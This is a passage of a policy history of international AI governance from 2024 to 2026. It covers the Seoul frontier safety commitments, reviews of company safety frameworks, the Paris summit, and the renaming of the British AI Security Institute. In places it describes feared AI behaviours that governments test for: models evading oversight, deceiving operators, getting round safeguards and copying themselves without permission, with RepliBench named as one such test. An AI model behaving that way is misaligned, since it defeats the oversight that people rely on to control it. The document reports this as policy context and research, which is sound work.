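
The most ambitious part of the ministers' statement concerns thresholds. A threshold is a level of danger set in advance, so that nobody has to decide under commercial pressure whether a finished model is too dangerous. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the level at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without proper safeguards. They also planned to define the capabilities that could create such risks.

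The ministers gave two examples of severe risk. A model might "meaningfully assist" people outside government in making or using chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. These examples covered misuse and loss of control in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration had. They did not include cyber-attacks, although the Declaration had named cybersecurity as one of its two areas of greatest concern.

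Someone would still have to decide what "meaningfully assist" means. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook helps a would-be attacker very little, because he could have bought the textbook. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) therefore focuses on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what existing tools allow. To set a threshold on this basis, governments would have to agree which existing tools to compare the model with, how to measure the extra help it gives, and how much extra help is too much.

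British ministers overstated the plan. They claimed in the UK government's press release for the second day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The governments had stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals "for consideration" before the Paris summit, so even full success would have given them just a draft to discuss there.

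Twenty-seven countries and the EU endorsed the ministers' statement. Mexico and New Zealand were among them, but China and Brazil, which had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, were not. According to the same press release, Chinese officials, academics and company representatives took part in the second day's discussions on safety. The British gave no reason for China's absence from the list and said they looked forward to working with the country further. Although China did not endorse the statement, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai had signed the company commitments the day before.

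### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments define frontier AI as Britain did for the Bletchley summit. Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. Naver and Samsung Electronics came from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The other three were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China.

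The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents. Its first four paragraphs describe a procedure that begins with a company assessing a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company has to consider how people might misuse the model and how well its safeguards work.

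The company then sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitors how close its models are to them. Next, it explains which safeguards it will use to stay below the thresholds, which might include changing how the model responds to certain requests or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft.

Last, the company states what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the threshold. If no safeguards can, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

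A company does not have to stop just because its model has a dangerous ability. For example, it may release a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon if it believes its filters will block every such request. If a tester then finds a reliable way past the filters, the company must raise its estimate of the remaining risk and either repair the filters or withdraw the model. These decisions therefore depend heavily on how well the company tests its own defences.

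The company also makes all the important judgments, choosing the threshold, estimating the risk and deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. Its home government may contribute "as appropriate". Other paragraphs cover the company's internal responsibilities and what it tells the public, though it may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial secrets. It may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The text contains no penalty for breaking a promise.

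The companies went further in Seoul than they had at the White House in July 2023, when they promised to test their models but not to stop if the results were bad. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. Each signatory also agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards, by the Paris summit of February 2025.

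### One clause in Anthropic's framework

Paragraph II, on thresholds, has four requirements that anyone can check against a company's published policy. The company must set thresholds, explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic is a useful test case because reviewers have generally rated its framework the best.

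Anthropic met the first demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists the company's four numbered thresholds and its checkpoint for autonomy. Two of the thresholds, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other two concern AI that can carry out AI research. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, interprets each threshold as the most risk Anthropic thinks its existing safeguards can manage. If a model crossed CBRN-3, for example, the company would need stronger safeguards.

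On the second demand, the institute found no account of how Anthropic had defined its thresholds. The company wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It did keep a list of particular weapons-related abilities that would lead it to add protections, which partly meets the third demand, but it shared the list only with selected organisations, including government testers and the Frontier Model Forum. It had a good reason, since a public list might tell attackers what to look for, and the commitments allow a company to keep such details private.

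That secrecy makes the last demand hard to meet. Government testers with access to both the list and the model might be able to judge whether the model has crossed the line, but the public has to rely on what Anthropic says. A company can therefore comply with most of the clause and still give outsiders little to check.

### Who published a framework

Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, bringing the total to 20 companies. Zhipu had until then been the only Chinese signatory (MLex, 2025). The newcomers could hardly write a serious policy in three days, so the fairest test of the deadline is what the original 16 had done.

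The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, graded the 16 companies after the deadline. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), which carries the group's press release, reports that ten had not fully kept their promise. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), which draws on the group's tracker, reports that six companies had met the commitments in full, four had met them in part and six had fallen short.

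METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, also tracks company policies. In mid-March 2025, about a month after the deadline, its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed seven of the 20 signatories without a framework, including Nvidia. IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents, which left 11 companies with a framework. Nvidia then published one, and METR's *Common Elements* (2025), an analysis from later that month, counted 12 companies, nine of them added since METR's previous comparison.

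By December 2025, the number was still 12. The table uses METR's list from that month and separates the original signatories from the later ones.

| Position in December 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | – |
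| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the original 16 companies therefore have a framework, which agrees with the Midas Project's count if its six failing grades went to the six companies without one. This is a fair result for a promise with no penalty. Some of these companies might have written a policy anyway, but it is hard to believe that nine would have done so that quickly without a summit to prepare for. Velasco and colleagues likewise credit the regular meetings with turning early discussions into firm commitments.

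Some signatories, however, still had no framework in December 2025, ten months after the Paris summit at which the frameworks were due. They included Mistral, the leading French developer, and all three Chinese signatories. Britain had presented the range of countries represented as a world first, but most of the companies that had produced frameworks by then were North American.

### What reviewers found in the frameworks

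A published framework might still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores need some care because aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from, and nobody should expect a two-year-old practice to match it. Stelling and colleagues accept this and offer a fairer comparison. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one company had already adopted each of those practices, so the others can't easily claim that they are impossible. The study also measures only what companies wrote down, and a firm may be more or less careful in practice.

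Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, although the Seoul text calls for thresholds that someone can assess. On loss of control, companies tended to describe open research questions instead of safeguards. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

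Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. This is worse than a low score, because the signatories had agreed to explain such changes publicly. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, had expected the commitments to help the public judge whether each company was doing enough. But outsiders can't easily judge that if they don't know whether a company changed a promise because it had learned something or because the promise had become inconvenient.

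The Future of Life Institute examines a company's whole approach to safety. Its panel of experts graded eight companies in December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*) and graded them again, along with Mistral, in July 2026. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), four of the original eight had slipped overall and only Meta had improved. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Among the other Seoul signatories, xAI received a D, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) a D- and Mistral an F.

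The Future of Life Institute observed that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, but it judged that these still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The grades reflect the opinions of a panel assembled by an advocacy group, so small differences between companies mean little. But the panel reached the same conclusion about vague thresholds and unclear authority as Stelling and colleagues, who had used a much more detailed method.

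### How the promise to stop weakened

The July 2026 reviewers were most worried about the promise to stop. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all signatories of the Seoul text, had each weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

Anthropic made the clearest change. Version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

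The headline states the aim, and the exception makes the reasoning fairly clear. If a careful company stops while its rivals continue, a dangerous model may appear anyway, perhaps from a developer with weaker safeguards. The careful company will lose customers, and possibly influence over the industry, without making anyone safer. A company that is far ahead can wait, because its pause would delay the danger.

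This argument has some merit, but if several companies adopt it, none of them has to stop in a close race, because none has a significant lead. Companies are also most tempted to cut corners in such a race. Two months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had warned that several frameworks already measured risk relative to competitors, and that this could let standards fall across the industry.

The new rule is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic signed in Seoul. The fourth paragraph of the commitments says a company must not develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold, and it makes no exception for a company in a close race. The commitments do let signatories change how they meet the agreed outcomes as the science develops, if they give their reasons. Anthropic could cite that clause, but it takes a generous reading to make it cover giving up the outcome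 itself.

### The thresholds that governments did not set

The governments did worse than the companies, as they do not appear to have agreed the thresholds they announced in Seoul, either by the Paris summit or since. Any such agreement would probably be reflected in the companies' frameworks, because paragraph II asks signatories to align their thresholds with international agreements that their home governments have joined. But the Frontier Model Forum found in June 2025 that the risks and thresholds in these frameworks still varied. Six months later, Stelling and colleagues still found thresholds without measurable conditions. In July 2026, Axios took the institute's findings to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

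The 27 governments' plan was weak from the start. The ministers appointed no one to draft the proposals and left the matter to a summit that another government would run. They had about nine months to settle a question that the companies, with far more technical staff, had not settled either. The companies at least had to publish something under their own names, so a watchdog group could grade each one the following week. The governments had made their plan collectively, so no single minister had to answer for its failure.

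Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who welcomed the commitments in Seoul, had argued that thresholds needed to be "interoperable", so that a limit set in one company or country would be meaningful in another. Governments had not agreed on a standard, so each company continued to decide how much risk to accept.

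## The Paris summit of 2025 and the American and British refusal to sign

Britain and the United States had done more than anyone else to make frontier AI a subject for governments. Both countries changed government in the nine months after the Seoul summit, and neither signed the Paris summit's statement of 11 February 2025, which barely covered frontier AI.

### New governments and a new Chinese model

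Labour won the British general election of July 2024 after promising to regulate the development of the most powerful AI models. Earlier governments had left existing regulators to oversee how people used AI, and had put no special legal duties on the companies building it. Labour had still not kept its promise when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reviewed British policy. Ministers were also keen on growth. In January 2025, Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, wrote that Britain should lead in "seizing the opportunities of AI, as we have done on AI safety". He seems to have thought that Britain had already achieved leadership on safety.

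Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI Executive Order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, which ended companies' duty to report their training plans and test results for the largest models. Trump signed his own order on 23 January, and his officials began writing an action plan. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime".

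In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and let anyone download it for free. Nvidia's share price had risen more than tenfold in two years on demand for its AI chips, but the German broadcaster DW reported that the price then fell by 17%.

DeepSeek's release also weakened an assumption behind the Bletchley agenda. Britain had counted on a few companies, most of them American, building the most capable models, so that a few governments could arrange tests with them. DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, and no company can withdraw a model that others have already copied. This gave governments a reason to cooperate more widely if they were worried about misuse, and a reason to move faster if they were worried about losing their lead.

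### How France rebuilt the programme

France had planned a different kind of summit well before January. A French team had worked on it for almost a year, with India as co-chair, and its working groups had been meeting since the summer of 2024. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes five tracks, each under its own envoy. The track on public-interest AI was meant to produce data sets, open models and other resources that any country could use. The others covered jobs and training, innovation and culture (including copyright), trust in AI, and global governance.

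The trust track covered safety alongside disinformation, ethics and discrimination. Britain had deliberately left the last three to other forums in its 2023 scope paper. The French organisers promised work on cybersecurity and on serious risks from malicious use, but their description of the track doesn't mention loss of control. Martin Tisné, the envoy for public-interest AI, wrote that "society must remain in control", but he was concerned with who makes the choices built into AI systems, such as whether more women find work.

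The French had a case for moving on from Bletchley. They said the first summit had begun building a scientific consensus about risk, and that the next step was to develop technical solutions and common standards. They also objected to how few countries had a say. According to the press kit, only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy, wanted to show people real uses of AI in "a shift from science fiction to reality". She didn't name anyone, but "science fiction" seemed to refer to the warnings about loss of control made in 2023.

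Safety had an even smaller place in the official aims. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three: wide access to "independent, safe and reliable AI", AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive governance.

France also wanted to promote itself as a place to build AI. The press kit has four pages on French strengths, including cheap nuclear electricity for data centres, and one page on trust. Euronews (2025) observed that France, unlike the British and South Korean hosts, had made clear that it was open for business.

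### The money and the new bodies

France announced that it had secured more than €109 billion in investment commitments for the next few years, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, announced €200 billion in European investment. A group of more than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the Commission planned to contribute the other €50 billion.

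These pledges were for future spending and cannot fairly be compared directly with Britain's £100 million for its taskforce, which paid for public servants rather than data centres. But they changed what counted as a successful summit. Britain had judged Bletchley by who agreed that there was a problem, while Macron could point to a sum of money, which is easier to explain to voters and gives the next host a figure to beat.

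The summit also launched a public-interest AI platform, run by a foundation called Current AI. Its founders want to support shared data, open models, computing power, training and audits, so that countries without large AI companies do not have to rely on what those companies sell. The French organisers said they wanted the platform because they expected the current path of development to widen the gap between those who control AI and those who only use it, and to concentrate progress in a few private firms. They also thought that scattered projects and scarce data were holding back work on problems such as cancer.

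France was using Britain's method from 2023, when Britain set up a new body with staff and money to work on its chosen subject. A platform for open models could help safety research by letting independent scientists examine more systems. But its purpose is to provide access, and it has no mandate to check whether a frontier model is dangerous.

The summit also addressed AI's energy use. The French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) announced a coalition of 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. The International Energy Agency promised an observatory to track how much electricity AI uses.

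### What happened to the Seoul promises

Officials had settled the Paris statement before the leaders met. EU governments received the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) on 7 February, ready for adoption, with only "a minor update in the title". Vance's speech four days later therefore can't explain what the statement leaves out. American officials may have influenced earlier drafts, but their reported objections concerned other parts of the text.

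The statement, in the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, sets six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability and international cooperation. In its one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", governments commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and working on transparency.

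| What governments had agreed or welcomed at Seoul | What the Paris statement does with it |
|---|---|
| Proposals for shared thresholds of severe risk, for consideration before Paris | Not mentioned |
| Concern about models that help make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight | Not mentioned; the paragraph on safety names only risks to information |
| Companies' promises to set limits and publish safety frameworks | "Voluntary commitments" noted, with no account of who had kept them |
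| Safety institutes and a network linking them | Not mentioned |
| A final International AI Safety Report before Paris | Not mentioned; governments reaffirm support for a new UN scientific panel |

The summit statement's omission of thresholds is awkward because ministers had named Paris as the place to consider them. The statement is short, but it covers market concentration and linguistic diversity and lists forthcoming conferences. Its omission of the scientific report is just as odd, because scientists had published the report on 29 January, less than two weeks before the summit.

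The French press kit had promised an opportunity to take stock of the companies' voluntary commitments, and several companies published their frameworks in time for the summit. According to CSIS, however, none of them presented its framework there, and they used the stage to show new products. The summit had served as a deadline for writing the frameworks, but leaders then made no public use of them.

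The Paris statement has a paragraph on safety and the summit programme had a track on it, so CSIS slightly overstates the change when it writes that safety seems to have disappeared from the official documents. But the statement did drop the distinction Britain had drawn between frontier AI and AI in general. Without it, "safe" is one of many adjectives, alongside "inclusive", "ethical" and "transparent", and does not commit a government to anything in particular.

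By 11 February, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission had signed the statement. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported 60 countries, apparently because it counted the two international bodies as countries. Two days later, 61 countries had signed. China signed, as China Daily's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported, and so did Brazil. Neither had endorsed the ministers' statement at Seoul. The Paris text did not mention thresholds or dangerous capabilities. That probably made it easier for many governments to accept, but it also gave Britain less reason to sign.

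### Why the United States refused

The American government did not give its reasons, as the Law Gazette noted. CSIS reports that officials disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. None of these complaints is about frontier risk, though a government with the same views might well have refused to sign a stronger safety text too.

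Vance's speech is the best guide to the American government's thinking. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began by dismissing safety as the theme of an earlier summit and said his subject was opportunity. He argued that American AI would remain the world standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers.

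Vance began his case against heavy regulation by saying that the companies demanding the strictest rules were often those that already dominated the market. He argued that when such a company asks for a safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule protects the public or the company. Critics of Bletchley, many of whom had very different politics from Vance, had made much the same argument in 2023. Vance gave the example of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which he said imposed endless compliance costs on smaller firms. He said some companies had simply blocked European users.

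Vance's argument is much stronger against broad laws such as the GDPR than against the kind of rule that Bletchley's supporters wanted. Regulation with high fixed costs hurts small firms more, but governments can write rules that apply only to the largest developers. The Executive Order that Trump had just revoked, for example, imposed its general reporting duty only above a computing threshold that very few start-ups could afford to reach.

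Vance also argued for speed, saying that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building reliable power plants and chip factories. This assumes that the main danger is falling behind. If frontier models can't do catastrophic harm for a long time, delay costs money and brings little benefit. But if they might soon help someone make a pathogen, building them first is not obviously a victory. None of Vance's four points addresses which case is more likely, although Bengio's scientists had published their evidence only two weeks earlier.

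Vance did take seriously the danger of AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. He said that such governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, military intelligence and propaganda, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse". He warned other countries that cheap technology from these governments would leave them with "an authoritarian master". DW connected the warning with DeepSeek, though Vance's own examples were security cameras and 5G equipment. His government therefore still accepted that AI could be dangerous, but thought the danger depended on who possessed it. The Bletchley agenda had also covered dangers that AI posed whoever owned it.

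Vance also used the speech to warn Europe. He said some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that "America cannot and will not accept that". He left without hearing the next speaker, von der Leyen.

Vance was closer to his hosts on the importance of safety than this suggests. Macron defended regulation, telling the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward", but CSIS found that both he and von der Leyen also played down risk in favour of investment and opportunity. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, credits Vance with changing the subject of the global debate. But France had rewritten the programme months before he spoke, although he put the change more bluntly than anyone else.

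### Why Britain refused

Britain said it agreed with much of the statement, but a government spokesperson told the BBC that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street described the problem as one of balance between opportunity and security. Downing Street denied following the Americans, and a spokesperson told the BBC, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest".

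On paper, the Americans and the British refused to sign for opposite reasons. The Americans reportedly thought the text contained too many multilateral commitments, while the British thought it was too vague.

Both British objections have some basis. On governance, the statement names the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe and others, and calls for them to avoid duplicating each other's work, but it doesn't set out which of them should do what. On security, it doesn't mention cyber-attacks or biological weapons, which Britain had put at the centre of the first summit. A note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits. That limit doesn't excuse the omission, because a criminal who asks a commercial chatbot for help with a pathogen is using a civil system, and the Bletchley Declaration covered biotechnology.

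Britain's explanation is less convincing as a full account of its decision, because the Bletchley Declaration, much of which Britain had written, also lacked practical detail. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. In July 2025, Lord Effingham asked in the House of Lords why Britain had refused to sign. Baroness Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, replied by letter, repeating the government's February wording almost exactly. She added that Britain had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it had not boycotted the French agenda.

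Britain had other reasons to avoid a public split with Washington. Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not retaliate immediately because it wanted to keep good relations with him. UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. None of this proves that the government's stated reasons were false. Ministers found the text weak and the Americans would not sign it, and the public record doesn't show how much each reason counted.

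Britain's security argument fits its decision, three days after the summit, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But its complaint about "practical clarity" would have been more convincing if it had passed its promised law on frontier AI, which Twycross was still describing as an "ambition" in July.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact criticised Britain's refusal to sign in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), and its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, told the BBC that the decision risked damaging the country's "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. Britain had helped to persuade 28 countries to endorse its own text at Bletchley in 2023. More than twice as many signed the Paris text, which praised the Bletchley summit, but Britain did not.

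### Missed opportunity or overdue widening

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In a statement published by Anthropic, he predicted that AI systems might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies in the lead, on security risks including loss of control, and on disruption to jobs. He was harsher in a podcast interview quoted in Reece (2025), predicting that "some people are going to look like fools" when others looked back in 2026 and 2027.

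Amodei's list went beyond the Bletchley agenda. His demand that democracies stay ahead of authoritarian states is close to Vance's position, and stricter controls on chips would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But he also asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous capabilities, including through outside testers, which would have put new obligations on his own company. He cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of voluntary action. A year later, Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from that policy, which supports his argument that voluntary plans need enforcement.

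The Future of Life Institute went further than Amodei and urged countries not to sign, because it found the statement vague and unambitious, a complaint similar to Britain's. CSIS describes lively side events where researchers discussed loss of control and Bengio presented the new evidence, but these took place well away from the main stage.

Others thought the change was overdue. eTrade for all called the summit a success, said it had brought "much-needed clarity" and welcomed the move from Bletchley's focus on risk towards innovation and the public good. France's count of 119 countries outside every major initiative lends this view some support. A farmer in Senegal will probably care more about whether AI works in her language than about whether a laboratory in California has set a threshold for biological weapons. Senegal had not been at Bletchley, but it signed in Paris.

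Groups concerned with present harms were less satisfied than the organisers. Müller and Spielkamp wrote *AI Action Summit in Paris* as directors of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions. They were pleased that the sustainability of AI had entered international politics and thought it was "there to stay", but they scorned the billion-dollar promises and the influence of large technology companies. In 2026, Alanoca and Okolo argued that the Paris summit had moved away from both governance and safety, towards innovation and the promotion of national AI companies. In their view, the summits had never put solidarity or social impact at the centre.

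Paris gave more prominence to the harms that worried Bletchley's critics, but the largest sums went to data centres and industry, which is a problem for a favourable reading of the summit. Governments could also have widened the agenda without dropping frontier safety. At Seoul, ministers added innovation and inclusivity and still wrote six paragraphs on safety, with examples of severe risk. The French could have kept two of those paragraphs and still covered jobs, energy and culture.

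Some European officials were so unhappy with the results that they told CSIS they were considering asking governments to stop holding the summits and rely instead on existing work at the UN and the Global Partnership on AI.

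## The renaming of the British and American institutes

Three days after refusing to sign the Paris statement, the British government removed "safety" from the name of the institute it had launched at Bletchley. The United States did the same with its institute less than four months later. The institutes' later work is better evidence than their names of how much of the Bletchley agenda survived.

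### What the two institutes were meant to do

Rishi Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023 (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute inherited the Frontier AI Taskforce's researchers and its chair, Ian Hogarth. The taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with policy officials.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute a mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced models, research safety, and share its findings with governments, companies and the public.

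Ministers expected the first tests to cover four areas. For misuse, testers would assess how much a model could help someone commit cybercrime or make a weapon. They would look for harms to society, including biased answers, invasions of privacy and psychological damage. They would attack a model's safeguards to see whether they held. For loss of control, they would check whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene.

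Such tests can miss a dangerous ability, a problem that officials called the "evaluation-capability gap", so the institute also had to improve testing methods. Ministers said it would not regulate anyone, declare any system safe or decide whether a company could release a model.

The American institute had a wider brief that included watermarking, discrimination and privacy. It leaned towards technical standards, the speciality of its parent agency, NIST. According to the US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), it would also work with similar institutes in allied countries and give researchers places to test for emerging risks.

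*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British and American institutes with Japan's as small technical bodies inside government that focus on advanced AI and have no power to regulate. It traces the model to Britain and reports that some critics thought the institutes neglected innovation and national competitiveness, while others thought they neglected fairness and bias. When the British and American governments revised their institutes in 2025, they did much to address the concern about competitiveness but did not address the one about bias.

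### What Peter Kyle announced in Munich

Peter Kyle, Britain's Technology Secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the name matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing". The institute's scientists were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and how it could undermine human control.

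Some of the announcement was new. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess whether frontier models could help with science with both peaceful and military uses. The National Cyber Security Centre would contribute its expertise on hacking. A few weeks after DeepSeek released its model, Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the public could download them.

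He also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that his department was dealing with those subjects elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that a system does what its supplier claims.

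### Whether the work had changed

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". In a statement to Parliament, he said that the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). He told a television reporter, in a clip credited to Brooksl, that he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing".

The founding paper contradicts "always", because it included biased answers and systemic discrimination in one of its four areas for testing. Ministers had also suggested that the institute might build tools to find bias in training data. Freedom of speech was not among the institute's original tasks, so Kyle was ruling out something that nobody had assigned to it. He may have been thinking of Washington, since JD Vance had told the Paris summit three days earlier that AI must stay free of ideological bias, but nothing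 in the British documents confirms this.

Kyle's account of what the institute did in practice was better supported. On its first anniversary, three months before the renaming, the AI Safety Institute gave three examples of risks worth measuring: models used for cyber-attacks, models that resist human control, and models that manipulate populations. By then it had also replaced its mission of minimising surprise, which still appears in the AI Safety Institute's *About us*, with one of giving governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI". The AI Security Institute's *About us* now uses the phrase "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which drops the word "safety" but describes nearly the same task. The institute also says that it develops and tests mitigations, so it tries to fix problems as well as find them.

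The institute's resources grew after the renaming. Shortly after Bletchley, the AI Safety Institute had "two dozen researchers". The AI Security Institute now reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight* says it received £240 million from the government in 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* gives the same figure. In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* described the institute then as testing the most powerful models before their release, the access Sunak had sought in 2023.

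Loss of control is the hardest test of Kyle's claim, because a government that no longer cared about it could have quietly dropped it under the new name. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model has the skills to copy itself and keep running without permission. The best models managed many of the separate steps, but the researchers did not think they could yet complete the whole process. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. It had already begun a £5 million programme, which the UK government said offered up to £200,000 a project for work on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. By November 2026, the Associated Press (2026) reported, the Prime Minister was citing the institute's belief that AI could advance beyond people's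 ability to control it.

The institute kept studying misuse and loss of control, with more people and money. Bias was no longer part of its research, and Kyle did not explain what would happen to the planned tests for privacy, psychological harm and effects on democracy.

### What "security" meant

The founding paper had kept the summit's broad definition of AI safety as preventing harms from AI, and defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack. The new name is slightly odd under those definitions, because checking whether a chatbot would help someone poison a reservoir counts as safety work, while security work would be stopping a spy from stealing the chatbot.

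Kyle used "security" to mean protecting the country, so most of the old safety work now came under that word. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* took the change to mean that the institute would now be "dedicated to developing strategies to counter AI cyber threats". The new name is easy to misread this way, but the interpretation is too narrow, since Kyle's speech also covered biological weapons and human control.

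Loss of control fits the term "security" less well than misuse does, because security officials usually look for an adversary, and there may be no one hostile behind a model that escapes its makers' control. Kyle dealt with this by citing the International AI Safety Report, which warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". He added that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

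The word "security" also affects how much the public learns. In 2023 ministers promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world", though only where it could do so safely. Kyle said in Munich that Britain could not discuss the results of its model tests publicly but would share them with allies. A detailed report on how a model helps someone make a nerve agent would teach readers to make one, which is a good reason for secrecy. But secrecy also makes it harder for anyone outside government to judge whether the institute tests models well.

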